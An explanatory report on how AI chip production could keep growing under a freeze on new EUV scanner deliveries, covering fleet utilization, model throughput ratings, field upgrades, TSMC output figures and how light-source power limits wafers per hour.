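# Leading-edge chip capacity growth without new EUV scanner deliveries

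## What sets the output of an EUV scanner fleet

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers need these scanners for the finest patterns in advanced processors and memory chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially. AI computing depends on those chips, so an agreement to slow its growth could limit shipments of new EUV scanners (a delivery cap) or stop them entirely (a freeze).

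Chip production could still rise under a freeze on new scanner deliveries. Chipmakers could run the installed base, meaning the scanners they have already received and can still use, for more hours, fit it with faster parts, or use each exposure to make chips that compute more. The limit on these gains depends on what happens between the scanner and a working AI chip.

### How a fab patterns a wafer

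A chip starts as a small rectangle on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The chip factory, or fab, forms the transistors first and then the wiring above them, one layer at a time. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, said in a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that each wafer goes through thousands of steps that deposit or remove material. Lithography determines where the material stays.

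For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical whose solubility changes where light strikes it. A scanner then shines light onto the resist in the pattern of a mask, which works as a stencil for that layer of the design. A developer fluid washes away the soluble resist, and the fab etches or fills the bare areas. The fab then strips off the remaining resist and begins the next layer.

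Patel estimates that a 3 nanometre wafer needs about 70 layers of lithography, 20 of which require EUV. Older machines print the other 50 with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. An EUV scanner therefore cannot make chips on its own. It prints the layers for which DUV light is too coarse or would need too many exposures. The most capable DUV machines are immersion scanners, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, the product page for its current main EUV model, describes EUV and DUV machines as complementary.

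An exposure pass is one trip of one wafer through an EUV scanner. A wafer that needs 20 EUV exposures makes 20 passes, with many other steps in between, and each new pattern must align with the ones beneath it. Overlay is the accuracy of this alignment, and Patel puts the permissible error at around 3 nanometres.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes processors for Nvidia and many others, calls its recent nodes N5, N3 and N2. The industry calls them 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, but these numbers are labels and no longer measure any one feature on the chip. A newer node packs more transistors into the same area and usually takes more EUV passes per wafer. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A dust particle, a misaligned layer or a broken line can ruin a chip after the scanner has made all 20 passes on it.

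### What happens inside the scanner

Laser pulses flatten a droplet of tin and then heat it until it gives off EUV light, which a collector gathers and sends into the optics. Air and glass absorb light of this wavelength, so the beam travels in a vacuum and bounces off mirrors, and the mask is a mirror too. The wafer and the mask sit on separate stages, which move in opposite directions while the light sweeps across one field of 26 by 33 millimetres. The wafer then shifts and the machine scans the next field, repeating this dozens of times per wafer.

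The time each sweep takes depends on the dose, which is the light energy the photoresist needs per unit of area, in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). A scanner can supply a higher dose by spending more time on each field or by having a higher source power, which is the strength of its light source in watts. The movements between fields take the same time at any dose, so doubling the dose at the same source power cuts the scanner's throughput by less than half.

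A figure for wafers per hour means little without the dose. A scanner's rated throughput is what the maker specifies at a stated dose, which is 30 mJ/cm² for the NXE:3800E. A fab whose resist needs a higher dose will get fewer wafers per hour from the same machine.

ASML sells two families of EUV scanner, which differ in numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The Low-NA family has an aperture of 0.33 and carries the prefix NXE. Its production models so far are, in order, the NXE:3400B, 3400C, 3600D and 3800E. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, and finance chief, Roger Dassen, expect to introduce the next model, the 3800F, in small quantities in 2027, according to *ASML Holding NV* (2026), the transcript of their October results interview. The High-NA family has an aperture of 0.55, carries the prefix EXE and prints finer features. Its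 models so far are the EXE:5000, which customers use mainly for research and development, and the EXE:5200B, which is for volume production.

Few High-NA machines are in place so far. In a report on ASML's 2025 results, Tom's Hardware counted an EXE:5200B at Intel, another system at the memory maker SK hynix and eight more with other partners. Intel has since begun using High-NA in production for its most advanced products, ASML (2026) announced in its July results interview. For the next few years, however, the number of Low-NA scanners will largely determine how much EUV work the industry can do.

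### The output identity

An accounting identity links the scanners to the computing power that comes out of the fabs:

**AI compute per year = scanners × hours in a year × availability × utilization × wafers per hour ÷ exposure passes per wafer × good chips per wafer × performance per chip**

Availability is the share of time a scanner can run production rather than being under repair or maintenance. Utilization is the share of that available time it spends processing production wafers. A scanner that is rarely down but often waits for wafers has high availability and low utilization. "Wafers per hour" here means the actual rate at the fab's own dose, which can be lower than the rated throughput.

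The terms up to and including wafers per hour give the number of exposure passes the fleet completes in a year. The number for a single machine is its effective output. The remaining terms convert passes into computing power. Together they give the compute per pass, which is the AI performance of the good chips divided by the number of passes used to make them.

A freeze on deliveries affects only the first factor, the number of scanners, which would stay level until chipmakers began to retire machines. Every other factor could keep rising. Because the factors multiply, improving three of them by 10% each would raise output by 33%.

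*Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes ASML's 2025 growth in service and upgrade sales mainly to a larger installed base, heavier use of the machines by certain customers, and more field upgrades to NXE scanners. A field upgrade is hardware or software that raises the performance of a machine already in a fab. These three causes correspond to scanners, utilization and (mostly) wafers per hour in the identity, and only the first would stop under a freeze.

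The identity gives the fabs' output only as long as EUV is the bottleneck. If a fab runs short of etching machines, DUV scanners, memory or electric power, a faster EUV scanner will wait longer for its next wafer, and lower utilization will offset the gain in wafers per hour. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) makes a similar point about ASML's coming models, whose effect on a fab depends on the exposures per wafer and on the other equipment there.

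### One scanner for one year

Suppose that a scanner processes 220 wafers per hour, is available 90% of the time, and is in use for 80% of its available time. These inputs are illustrative. The speed is the one that ASML in January 2026 called the final throughput of the NXE:3800E, while the two percentages are round numbers and describe no particular fab. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

220 × 8,760 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 1.39 million exposure passes per year

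At 20 passes per wafer, the scanner can support about 69,000 wafers a year. In practice, fabs spread a wafer's EUV layers over several scanners, so this figure represents each machine's share of the work.

Patel does a similar calculation starting from AI compute, which he measures by the electric power of the data centre that houses it. He estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin generation takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the working memory of computers. Together these need roughly 2 million EUV passes, of which the 3 nanometre wafers account for 1.1 million. He assumes that a scanner handles about 75 wafers per hour and is up 90% of the time, which gives about 590,000 passes a year, and concludes that a gigawatt needs three and a half scanners.

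The illustrative scanner completes more than twice as many passes, and at its pace a gigawatt would need fewer than one and a half machines. Patel does not explain the figure of 75 wafers per hour. It may account for older machines, higher doses and idle time, or it may just be a cautious rule of thumb. If real fleets average anything near 75, they run far below the current model's rated speed, and closing some of that gap would increase output without new deliveries. There is less room for growth if fleets already run much closer to the rated speed.

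He also says that he leaves improvements in throughput per machine out of the calculation for simplicity. On that basis, he estimates that there will be 700 scanners by the end of the decade, enough to make chips for 200 gigawatts a year if all of them were used for AI. This shortcut is reasonable for a podcast and may not mislead much if deliveries continue. Under a freeze, it would omit most of what needs estimating, because growth would then come mainly from output per scanner and compute per pass.

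### Capacity, output and growth

Capacity is what a set of machines could produce under stated conditions, and output is what they do produce. Tom's Hardware reports that the NXE:3800F will process 30 more wafers per hour than its predecessor, or 21,600 more exposures per month. That is the gain in capacity if the scanner never stops (30 wafers times 24 hours times 30 days). With the illustrative availability and utilization, the estimated gain in output is about 15,600 exposures per month.

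A fab's wafer starts can also change while its scanners make the same number of exposure passes. Fabs usually state their size in wafer starts per month, the number of fresh wafers that enter the line. The scanner in the example supports about 5,800 wafer starts per month at 20 passes per wafer. If the fab moves to a process with 25 passes, the same scanner supports about 4,600. The fab can still produce more AI compute if the chips on each wafer improve enough to more than offset the fall in wafer starts.

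For a forecast, the most important distinction is between a one-time gain and a yearly growth rate. Raising utilization from 80% to 90% adds 12.5% to output once. If a fab spreads that increase over three years, output grows 4% a year for those three years, and then the growth stops. Availability, utilization and yield cannot exceed 100%. At the illustrative values, raising both availability and utilization to 100% would increase a scanner's output by 39%, but a real scanner would gain less because it needs maintenance. Wafers per hour and performance per chip have physical limits but no maximum set by definition, and these are the factors that could keep growing for many years.

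Finally, the identity describes a flow of new chips. If no new scanners were delivered and every other factor stayed constant, the fleet would still produce the same number of new AI chips every year. The stock of chips in data centres, and with it the world's computing power, would keep growing as long as new chips outnumbered the ones that operators retired.

### What a freeze would forgo

ASML is expanding EUV production faster than at any other time in its history. It shipped 44 Low-NA scanners in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In its July 2026 results release, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for around 65 in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was investigating a further 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* and Tom's Hardware both convert those percentages into about 85 machines for 2027 and 110 for 2028.

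| Year | Low-NA EUV scanners | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | Shipped |
| 2026 | About 65 | Planned shipments for the year |
| 2027 | About 85 | Implied by a planned 30% increase |
| 2028 | About 110 | Implied by a further 30%, under study |

In October Fouquet said that even the two increases would not allow ASML to meet its customers' needs, and that the company was looking for ways to go further, especially in 2028 and beyond. Customers are already placing orders for 2028, and some want to order for 2029 or 2030. A new site in Eindhoven will not help in time, since ASML will complete its first phase only in 2029, as CNA (2026) reports. As recently as March, Patel expected ASML to reach a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, but the July plan would reach that level in 2028.

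A freeze from the start of 2027 would therefore forgo about 195 Low-NA scanners in its first two years. Patel puts the installed base at roughly 250 to 300 machines before this year's deliveries. Another 65 would bring it to 315 to 365 at the end of 2026. The planned deliveries would then enlarge the fleet by about a quarter in each of 2027 and 2028. Because new scanners are faster than the average machine in the field, the loss in exposure passes would be proportionally larger than the loss in machines.

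Some of that loss would fall on memory, because SK hynix, Samsung and Micron also use EUV for the finest layers of DRAM. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips placed next to the processor. By Patel's figures, about 900,000 of the 2 million EUV passes behind a gigawatt go to wafers other than the 3 nanometre ones. Nearly all of these are DRAM wafers, which works out at around five passes per wafer. A DRAM wafer needs far fewer passes than a processor wafer, but a gigawatt takes three times as many DRAM wafers.

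The memory share is growing, too. ASML said in January that DRAM makers were using more EUV layers on their newest nodes, and its *Strategic report* for 2025 links this to a lower cost per exposure. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and for 40% of its order backlog at the end of 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Both percentages include DUV machines and other equipment, so they are only a loose guide to where the new EUV scanners are going. Still, they show that counting only the scanners in processor fabs misses a large part of the fleet that AI compute depends on.

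A freeze would also take time to reduce chip output. ASML takes each scanner apart for shipping, and reassembling and testing it at the customer's site takes many months. According to heise online, chips from a new production line reach stores more than a year after the lithography system is delivered. If the freeze began at the start of 2027, many of the roughly 65 machines from 2026 would still be entering production during 2027, and most of the chip shortfall would not begin to show until 2028.

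## How output per installed scanner has grown since 2019

Chipmakers get far more wafers out of the average EUV scanner than they did in 2019. Part of that growth came from faster new models joining the fleet, and a freeze on deliveries would end it. The rest came from higher output from machines already in the fabs, which could continue to rise. The past growth rate is therefore a poor guide to growth under a freeze unless one separates these two sources.

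A scanner's rated throughput is measured under good conditions. For the NXE:3800E, *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by ASML staff, specifies the dose, 96 full fields per wafer and a clean collector. In a fab, the collector gets dirty, and the machine spends hours under repair or waiting for wafers. These losses lower effective output, which can rise for years as they shrink, even if the rating stays the same.

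### Rated speeds by model

The table uses a dose of 30 mJ/cm² throughout. ASML rated its older models at 20 mJ/cm² and its newer ones at 30, so comparing the original ratings would understate the progress between models. The speeds for the two oldest models come from a roadmap by Maas and colleagues that has no dose printed on it. The roadmap's speeds for the 3600D and 3800E match their ratings at 30 mJ/cm², so the older speeds are probably at that dose too.

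| Low-NA model | Year | Rated wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 2018 or earlier | 112 | – |
| NXE:3400C | 2019 | 135 | 21% |
| NXE:3600D | 2021 | 160 | 19% |
| NXE:3800E, first configuration | Around the end of 2023 | 195 | 22% |
| NXE:3800E, full specification | 2025 | 220 | 13% |
| NXE:3800E, with 2026 upgrade | 2026 | 230 | 5% |
| NXE:3800F | Announced for early 2027 | 260 | 13% |

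The rated speed of the best available machine has roughly doubled since 2018, or about 9% a year. Stronger light sources account for part of this increase. ASML says the 3800E also has a new bottom module with faster wafer stages and a new wafer handler. Early in 2026, ASML raised the 3800F's specification from 250 to 260 wafers per hour before the machine's release, according to a transcript of the company's April results call in *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播* (業績會第一現場, 2026).

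### What the world's fleet has produced

Maas and colleagues also report that the cumulative number of wafers exposed on EUV scanners was 4 million at the end of 2018, 10 million at the end of 2019, 26 million at the end of 2020, 59 million at the end of 2021 and 111 million at the end of 2022. These figures are almost certainly exposure passes, not separate wafers. Over the same period, the number of scanners shipped rose from 27 to 181.

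Output per scanner is each year's passes divided by the average number of scanners shipped. The last two columns of the table are calculated as if ASML had shipped only 3400Bs up to the end of 2019, only 3400Cs in 2020 and only 3600Ds in 2021 and 2022. Deliveries of the models actually overlapped, but not by enough to change the results much.

| Year | Exposure passes | Average number of scanners | Passes per scanner | Estimated average rating (wafers per hour) | Output as share of nonstop running at that rating |
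|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 million | 40 | 150,000 | 112 | 15% |
| 2020 | 16 million | 69 | 232,000 | 117 | 23% |
| 2021 | 33 million | 106 | 311,000 | 128 | 28% |
| 2022 | 52 million | 154 | 338,000 | 138 | 28% |

Output per scanner rose by a factor of 2.25 from 2019 to 2022, or 31% a year. Because machines arrive during the year, the factor is 1.8 if one divides by the fleet at the start of each year and 2.5 if one divides by the fleet at the end. Growth slowed sharply by all three measures. By the first, it fell from 55% in 2020 to 34% in 2021 and 8% in 2022.

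In the first quarter of 2023, the fleet made another 13 million passes. That matches the average quarterly pace for 2022, but with about 186 scanners, so the annual rate per scanner fell to around 280,000. Fabs most likely had less work for the scanners, since the machines themselves had not become slower. Output figures depend on demand for chips as well as the ability to make them.

Output also varies widely around these averages. One scanner exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2020, 15 did in 2021, and 51 did in 2022. Those 51 must have made about half of all passes in 2022, so the others averaged at most 257,000. A 3600D set the record for a full week in June 2022, at over 2,900 wafers a day. At that pace, a scanner would make more than a million passes a year, three times the fleet average. That pace is about 76% of what the machine would do if it ran nonstop at its rated speed.

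By these counts, the 2022 fleet averaged only 43 wafers per hour at 90% uptime. Patel's figure is 75 at the same uptime, or 590,000 passes a year, which would require output per scanner to have risen by about 75% since 2022. Faster models and strong demand for AI chips make a large rise plausible. But although his figure seemed low next to the rating of a current machine, it is no longer obviously cautious.

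### TSMC's thirtyfold increase

TSMC, which has the largest EUV fleet of any chipmaker, said at a symposium in May 2024 that its number of EUV tools had grown tenfold between 2019 and 2023 and its output of EUV wafers thirtyfold. *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (Shilov, 2024) reported both figures, and TSMC repeated the tenfold figure in a statement to The Register, according to DigiTimes (2024). Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* later described the thirtyfold growth as "over six years", but TSMC's comparison covers four.

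Total output grew thirtyfold while the number of scanners grew tenfold, which suggests that output per scanner tripled. TSMC claims only that wafers per day per scanner doubled. Different base years probably explain much of the gap.

The tenfold growth in TSMC's EUV fleet seems to be counted from early 2019, just as the company was beginning to make chips with EUV. TSMC said it had 42% of the world's EUV tools in 2019. ASML had shipped 53 by the end of that year, which would give TSMC about 22. Ten times that is 220, more than the 190 scanners ASML had shipped to all its customers by March 2023. Tom's Hardware puts TSMC's fleet at 130 in mid-2024. A tenth of that is 13, which is 42% of the 31 scanners ASML had shipped by the end of March 2019.

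The wafer figure must also start from a very low base. If TSMC had made 42% of the world's EUV passes in 2019, it would have made 2.5 million. Thirty times that is 76 million, but the whole world made only 52 million in 2022.

When a chipmaker starts up a new technology, some of its installed scanners are still being tested and process few production wafers, so almost any later year looks good by comparison. The doubling per tool is the better figure because TSMC measured it directly, though it also starts from this period. If TSMC's mix of models was like the world's, scanners with faster ratings account for a factor of about 1.3. The remaining factor of about 1.5 equals growth of 11% a year. TSMC credits changes to dose and photoresist, as well as better pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off the mask.

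Output per scanner can vary widely between owners. In 2021 TSMC said it had 50% of the world's installed EUV scanners and 65% of the wafer moves on them (Zafar, 2021, *TSMC Shares Major EUV Chipmaking Lead and Plans For 2nm Production Plant*). Its scanners therefore averaged almost twice as many wafer moves as other owners' scanners. Some of those owners were probably at an earlier stage of production, so the gap does not prove that TSMC ran comparable machines twice as well.

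### New machines and better use of old ones

The estimated average rating of the world's scanner fleet rose from 112 to 138 wafers per hour between 2019 and 2022, so new models contributed a factor of 1.23. Output per scanner rose by a factor of 2.25, which leaves a factor of 1.82 for everything else. New models contributed 7% a year and everything else 22%.

Using the larger of these rates in a forecast would be a serious mistake, because most of the gain came while fabs were bringing EUV into volume production, which happens only once. After removing the effect of new models, output per scanner rose by 48% in 2020, 23% in 2021 and 1% in 2022. The 2022 figure ranges from −5% to +4% depending on whether one counts scanners at the start or the end of each year.

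Older machines could still have been improving despite the 1% figure. ASML shipped 54 scanners in 2022, and many of them would have counted as installed for months before they produced many wafers. Some older machines do appear to have improved. Under the assumption above, customers had received at most 42 of the 3600D model by the start of 2022, yet 51 scanners passed half a million wafers that year. At least nine of those were therefore 3400s, or new arrivals that reached full production within months.

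Under a freeze on deliveries, chipmakers would get more output per scanner on average as the last scanners delivered finished starting up and reached full production. Leaving out the scanners delivered in 2022 would raise that year's average by up to 21%. The fleet is now growing more slowly in percentage terms, so the gain would be smaller, and it would end within a year or two.

The wafer counts from Maas and colleagues end in March 2023. Rated speeds partly cover the period since then, in which new models have continued to matter a great deal. In mid-2025 ASML expected its advanced customers to add 30% more EUV capacity than in 2024 with about the same number of scanners, thanks to the faster 3800E, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). A freeze on deliveries would have prevented that entire 30% increase as well as the rest of the capacity from those scanners.

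The gain from upgrading installed machines is harder to estimate. The clearest case is the 3800E, for which ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025) mentions a large number of field upgrades to 220 wafers per hour in the first half of that year. Every 3800E can be upgraded further, to 230 wafers per hour, and ASML's chief executive said in April that customers can usually get such upgrades with "a software switch and some qualifications", according to 業績會第一現場.

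Much of the 3800E's improvement only brought it up to the throughput ASML had already promised. In 2023, before shipping the model, the company set a target of at least 220 wafers per hour. It then delivered machines at 195 and upgraded them later. Only the last 10 wafers per hour of the improvement exceed the original target. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* notes that the upgrades moved a substantial part of its EUV revenue from new systems to the installed base business.

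A rough estimate for the whole fleet needs the number of machines. ASML had shipped 190 by March 2023, and it sold 44 in 2024, as heise online reported, and another 44 in 2025. With the rest of 2023, the total at the end of 2025 was probably a little over 300, slightly more than Patel's range. Suppose it was 310. The possible gains in the fleet's total rated speed are then as follows:

- **3800Es:** if all 88 scanners from 2024 and 2025 were 3800Es that went from 195 to 230, the fleet gained about 6%. This is too high, since some of the 88 were older models or arrived at 220.
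- **3600Ds:** ASML reached 185 wafers per hour on a 3600D at its own site in late 2022. If customers have since brought about 137 of these machines from 160 to 185, the fleet gained about 7%.
- **3400Bs and 3400Cs:** ASML's 2023 roadmap includes upgrades to 137, 145 and 160 wafers per hour. If these added 25 wafers per hour to each of the 85 oldest machines, the fleet gained about 4%. Some fabs may have installed them before 2023.

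Together these come to about 17%, or 4% a year over the four years from 2023 to 2026. The estimate depends heavily on how many owners bought the upgrades, and there could be faster upgrades for the older models by now. Sales figures show strong demand. ASML expects revenue from service and upgrades to grow by more than 30% in 2026, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). But revenue also rises with prices and the number of machines under service, so it cannot be converted into wafer output.

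The 4% rate covers only rated speed. Changes in dose, uptime and hours of use also affect output, but the global data do not separate them. TSMC's 11% a year includes these changes, but it also includes the start-up years and comes from the company with the most EUV experience. A reasonable estimate of past growth for a mature fleet is between these two rates, and the evidence better supports the lower end.

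### One scanner from 2021 to 2026

A single machine illustrates the same distinction. Suppose a chipmaker bought a 3600D, then rated at 160 wafers per hour, in 2021 and has kept it since. Suppose also that by 2022 it was among the busier scanners in the world, with 500,000 passes a year. That is 36% of what it would make running nonstop at its rated speed.

If an upgrade has since brought the scanner bought in 2021 to 185 wafers per hour and nothing else has changed, it now makes about 578,000 passes a year, a gain of 16%, or 3% a year over five years. A new scanner bought in 2026, the 3800E, processes 230 wafers per hour, 44% more than the 2021 model originally did. The upgrade has therefore delivered a little over a third of the improvement available in a new machine. A stronger light source alone would probably not close the gap, because the 3800E also relies on faster stages and a faster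 wafer handler.

Running a scanner for more hours could raise its output much more than speeding it up. With the illustrative 90% availability and 80% utilization from the previous section, the scanner would make about 1.01 million passes a year at its original 160 wafers per hour, and 1.17 million at 185. Most of the increase from 500,000 would come from the extra hours of exposure. Checking whether real scanners have made that jump would require the fabs' own wafer logs. A chipmaker whose scanners were already that busy in 2022 could have gained little more output except by speeding them up.

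A 3800E delivered in early 2024 at 195 wafers per hour has become 18% faster in two years. But new 3800Es have shipped at full specification since 2025, so the newest machines in the fleet at the start of a freeze would already have most of that gain.

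## Light-source power and wafers per hour

A stronger light source shortens exposures but not the movements between them, so each added watt increases throughput less as exposures get shorter. ASML has demonstrated a source with about twice the power of the one in its current Low-NA scanner, and it expects its machines to process 50% more wafers per hour by 2030. Whether power alone could achieve that increase depends on how much time the scanner spends on steps other than exposure.

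### From tin droplet to wafer

A nozzle fires droplets of molten tin, each 20 to 30 micrometres across, into a near-vacuum. According to ASML, the droplets travel at 70 metres per second, and the nozzle fires 50,000 of them per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, then a stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser heats the tin to about 500,000 kelvin, turning it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The tin atoms lose up to 13 electrons each, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, and the plasma emits a broad spectrum of light that includes EUV.

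The first pulse spreads out the tin droplet, which is otherwise much smaller than the main laser beam. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues explain in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (2017) that a wider, less dense target absorbs the beam more evenly, so more of the tin emits EUV light. They put the conversion efficiency, the share of laser energy that becomes EUV light of a usable wavelength, at about 5%, compared with about 1% without the first pulse.

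Most of the EUV light never leaves the source. Fomenkov and colleagues state that 200 W of source power takes more than 20 kW of laser power, and their other figures roughly explain why. At 5% conversion, 20 kW of laser light makes 1,000 W of EUV light. If the plasma radiates evenly in all directions, a collector mirror of the size they describe catches about 44% of that light. Thin hydrogen gas in the chamber absorbs another 20 to 30%, and the collector reflects less than 70% of what reaches it. That leaves roughly 220 W at the small opening between the source and the scanner, where ASML measures source power.

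Beyond that opening, the light bounces off about ten more mirrors before it reaches the wafer. If each reflects 67%, only 2% gets through. The real share is smaller because 67% is the peak reflectivity and there are other losses on the way. Fomenkov and colleagues calculated that a 200 W source would put about 0.55 W on the wafer, or 0.3%. Raising the reflectivity of all ten mirrors from 67% to 68% would deliver 16% more light, because the gain compounds at each mirror.

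The pellicle over the mask also absorbs some light. The mask reflects the light, so each ray crosses the pellicle twice, on the way in and on the way out. A pellicle that transmits 90% in one crossing transmits 81% in two. In the pellicle roadmap of Maas and colleagues, transmission per crossing rises from over 90% to over 94%. At 94%, two crossings would transmit 88%.

### The rise in source power

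ASML's first prototype delivered 1 W in 2010, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Power has risen since then through stronger lasers and better conversion of their light into EUV. Fomenkov and colleagues report that the 10 W source of 2011 put about 8 kW of laser light on the droplets and converted 0.8% of it. A 50 W development source in 2013 put 12 kW on the droplets and converted 2.5%. Each source also holds some power in reserve to even out the pulses, since every field must receive almost exactly the same dose. That reserve fell from about 45% in 2011 to 30% in 2013.

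| Date | Source power | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 W | First prototype scanner |
| 2011 | Up to 10 W | Machines for process development at customers |
| Mid-2014 | Over 40 W | First NXE:3300 systems |
| Early 2016 | 210 W | One-hour run on a modified NXE:3300B |
| 2018 | 250 W | Volume production at 125 wafers per hour |
| 2022 | 500 W | Prototype source |
| End of 2023 | About 400 W | First configuration of the NXE:3800E |
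| April 2025 | 1,000 W | Research demonstration, made public in February 2026 |
| By 2025 | Over 500 W | NXE:3800E at 220 wafers per hour |
| Early 2026 | 600 W | Strongest industrial source, on High-NA scanners |
| About 2030 | 1,000 W | Target for production |
| No date | 1,500 W, then 2,000 W | Longer-term possibilities |

The 1,000 W demonstration took place at ASML's site near San Diego. According to CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026), Michael Purvis, who leads the company's work on EUV source technology, told Reuters that the system met all the requirements a customer would set. The test source used about 100,000 droplets per second and hit each with three laser pulses. The first flattened the droplet, the second thinned it, and the third turned it into plasma. Current machines use only one pulse to shape the droplet.

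The droplet rate rises by two-thirds, from the 60,000 per second ASML gives for its latest commercial sources to 100,000, although Reuters described the increase as a doubling. Source power also rises by two-thirds, from 600 W to 1,000 W. If the 600 W source runs at 60,000 droplets per second, each droplet would therefore supply the same 10 millijoules of EUV light as before. Reaching 1,500 W would take either 150,000 droplets per second or 50% more light from each droplet. Purvis sees "a reasonably clear path" to 1,500 W and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000 W, but gave no dates for either.

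A company spokesperson said that nothing now prevents the source from being industrialized (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). But in Heise's *EUV Lithography*, a spokesperson called the tests a research milestone, not a commercial one, and said that the scanner itself still had to change. Both statements can be true if the remaining work is engineering, which could still take years. ASML has not confirmed that scanners already in fabs could be fitted with the new source.

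Teun van Gogh, who runs ASML's Low-NA business, expects customers to process about 330 wafers per hour on each machine by the end of the decade, up from 220 in early 2026. That would be growth of about 9% a year from the 230 of the latest 3800E upgrade, the same rate at which rated speeds have risen since 2018. Progress may be uneven, because Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech, plans to increase speed* lists a model with over 280 wafers per hour for 2029 and puts the 1,000 W machine in 2030 or later. In the longer term, ASML's former technology chief Martin van den Brink proposed 400 to 500 wafers per hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML sets new EUV chipmaking density record, proposes Hyper-NA tools* (2024). Van Gerven expects throughput to reach the same range eventually.

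### How long a wafer takes

The time a scanner spends on one wafer has two parts:

**Time per wafer = overhead + dose × exposed area ÷ power at the wafer**

The time a scanner spends on each wafer consists of overhead and exposure time. Overhead is the time for stepping between fields, exchanging wafers and any alignment that holds up exposure. ASML's scanners have two wafer stages and measure one wafer while they expose another, which keeps most of the alignment out of the overhead. Exposure time halves if the power at the wafer doubles or if the photoresist needs half the dose.

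The standard speed test exposes 96 full fields of 26 by 33 millimetres, or 824 square centimetres. This is more than the wafer's area because fields at the edge extend past it. At 30 mJ/cm², each wafer needs about 25 joules of light. ASML does not publish the overhead, but the scanner's speeds at two power levels are enough to calculate it if nothing else changed.

The most widely published pairs of source power and throughput are 600 W with 220 wafers per hour and 1,000 W with 330, both given in Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026). Each wafer takes 16.4 seconds at 220 wafers per hour and 10.9 seconds at 330. If the dose is equal and source power accounts for the whole difference, exposure takes 13.6 seconds at 600 W and 8.2 seconds at 1,000 W, leaving 2.7 seconds of overhead per wafer. This overhead is calculated from the published pairs,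 and ASML has not stated a figure for it.

An overhead of 2.7 seconds is hard to believe. Spread over 96 fields, it allows 28 milliseconds per field and leaves no time for exchanging wafers. In that time the wafer stage has to reverse its scanning direction and move 26 millimetres sideways to the next field. Even if the stage accelerated steadily for half the distance and braked equally hard for the other half, the sideways move would take 13 times the acceleration of gravity. The stage would then have to be steady to within nanometres immediately.

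Older figures also suggest a longer overhead. Fomenkov and colleagues assumed that a scanner making 100 wafers per hour would have its light on 60% of the time, which leaves about 14 seconds of overhead per wafer. ASML has since made its stages faster, but cutting the overhead to 2.7 seconds would be a fivefold improvement.

The most likely explanation is that the two published pairs describe different kinds of machine. The 600 W source belongs to High-NA scanners, while the 3800E reaches 220 wafers per hour with a little over 500 W, as Hummler (2024) of ASML states in *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography*. Replacing 600 W with 500 W in the same calculation doubles the overhead to 5.5 seconds.

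A better comparison uses one model at two power levels. According to Maas and colleagues, the 3800E was due to start at 400 W, and its first rated speed was 195 wafers per hour. If the increase to 220 wafers per hour came entirely from raising the power to 500 W, each wafer now takes 8.4 seconds of exposure and 8.0 seconds of overhead.

That estimate is sensitive to the exact power levels, which Maas and colleagues give only as orders of magnitude. The overhead would be nearly 11 seconds if the machine needed 550 W for 220 wafers per hour, and a little over 5 seconds if the first configuration already had 420 W. An overhead of 8 seconds also implies that 0.6% of source power reaches the wafer, twice the share that Fomenkov and colleagues calculated for a much older scanner. Still, it allows about 83 milliseconds per field, which is far easier to reconcile with the mechanics.

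### Why each watt buys less

The table lists speeds calculated for a range of source powers using both overheads, with the dose, optics and stages unchanged.

| Source power | Wafers per hour with 2.7 s overhead | Wafers per hour with 8.0 s overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 500 W | 189 | 220 |
| 600 W | 220 | 241 |
| 1,000 W | 330 | 296 |
| 1,500 W | 440 | 334 |
| 2,000 W | 528 | 358 |
| Unlimited | 1,320 | 452 |

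With the longer overhead, raising source power from 500 W to 600 W adds 21 wafers per hour, while an increase five times as large, from 1,500 W to 2,000 W, adds 23. At 1,000 W the scanner would spend two-thirds of its time on overhead, so further gains would have to come mainly from faster mechanics.

A fab would benefit more from a more powerful source if its resist needs a higher dose. At 30 mJ/cm² and with 8.0 seconds of overhead, doubling power from 500 W to 1,000 W raises throughput by 35%. At 60 mJ/cm², the same change raises it by 51%, from 145 to 220 wafers per hour. Any loss of light also lowers throughput. A pellicle that transmits 81% of the light over two crossings would cut a 3800E's throughput from 220 to about 196 wafers per hour, if the scanner's rating assumes no pellicle.

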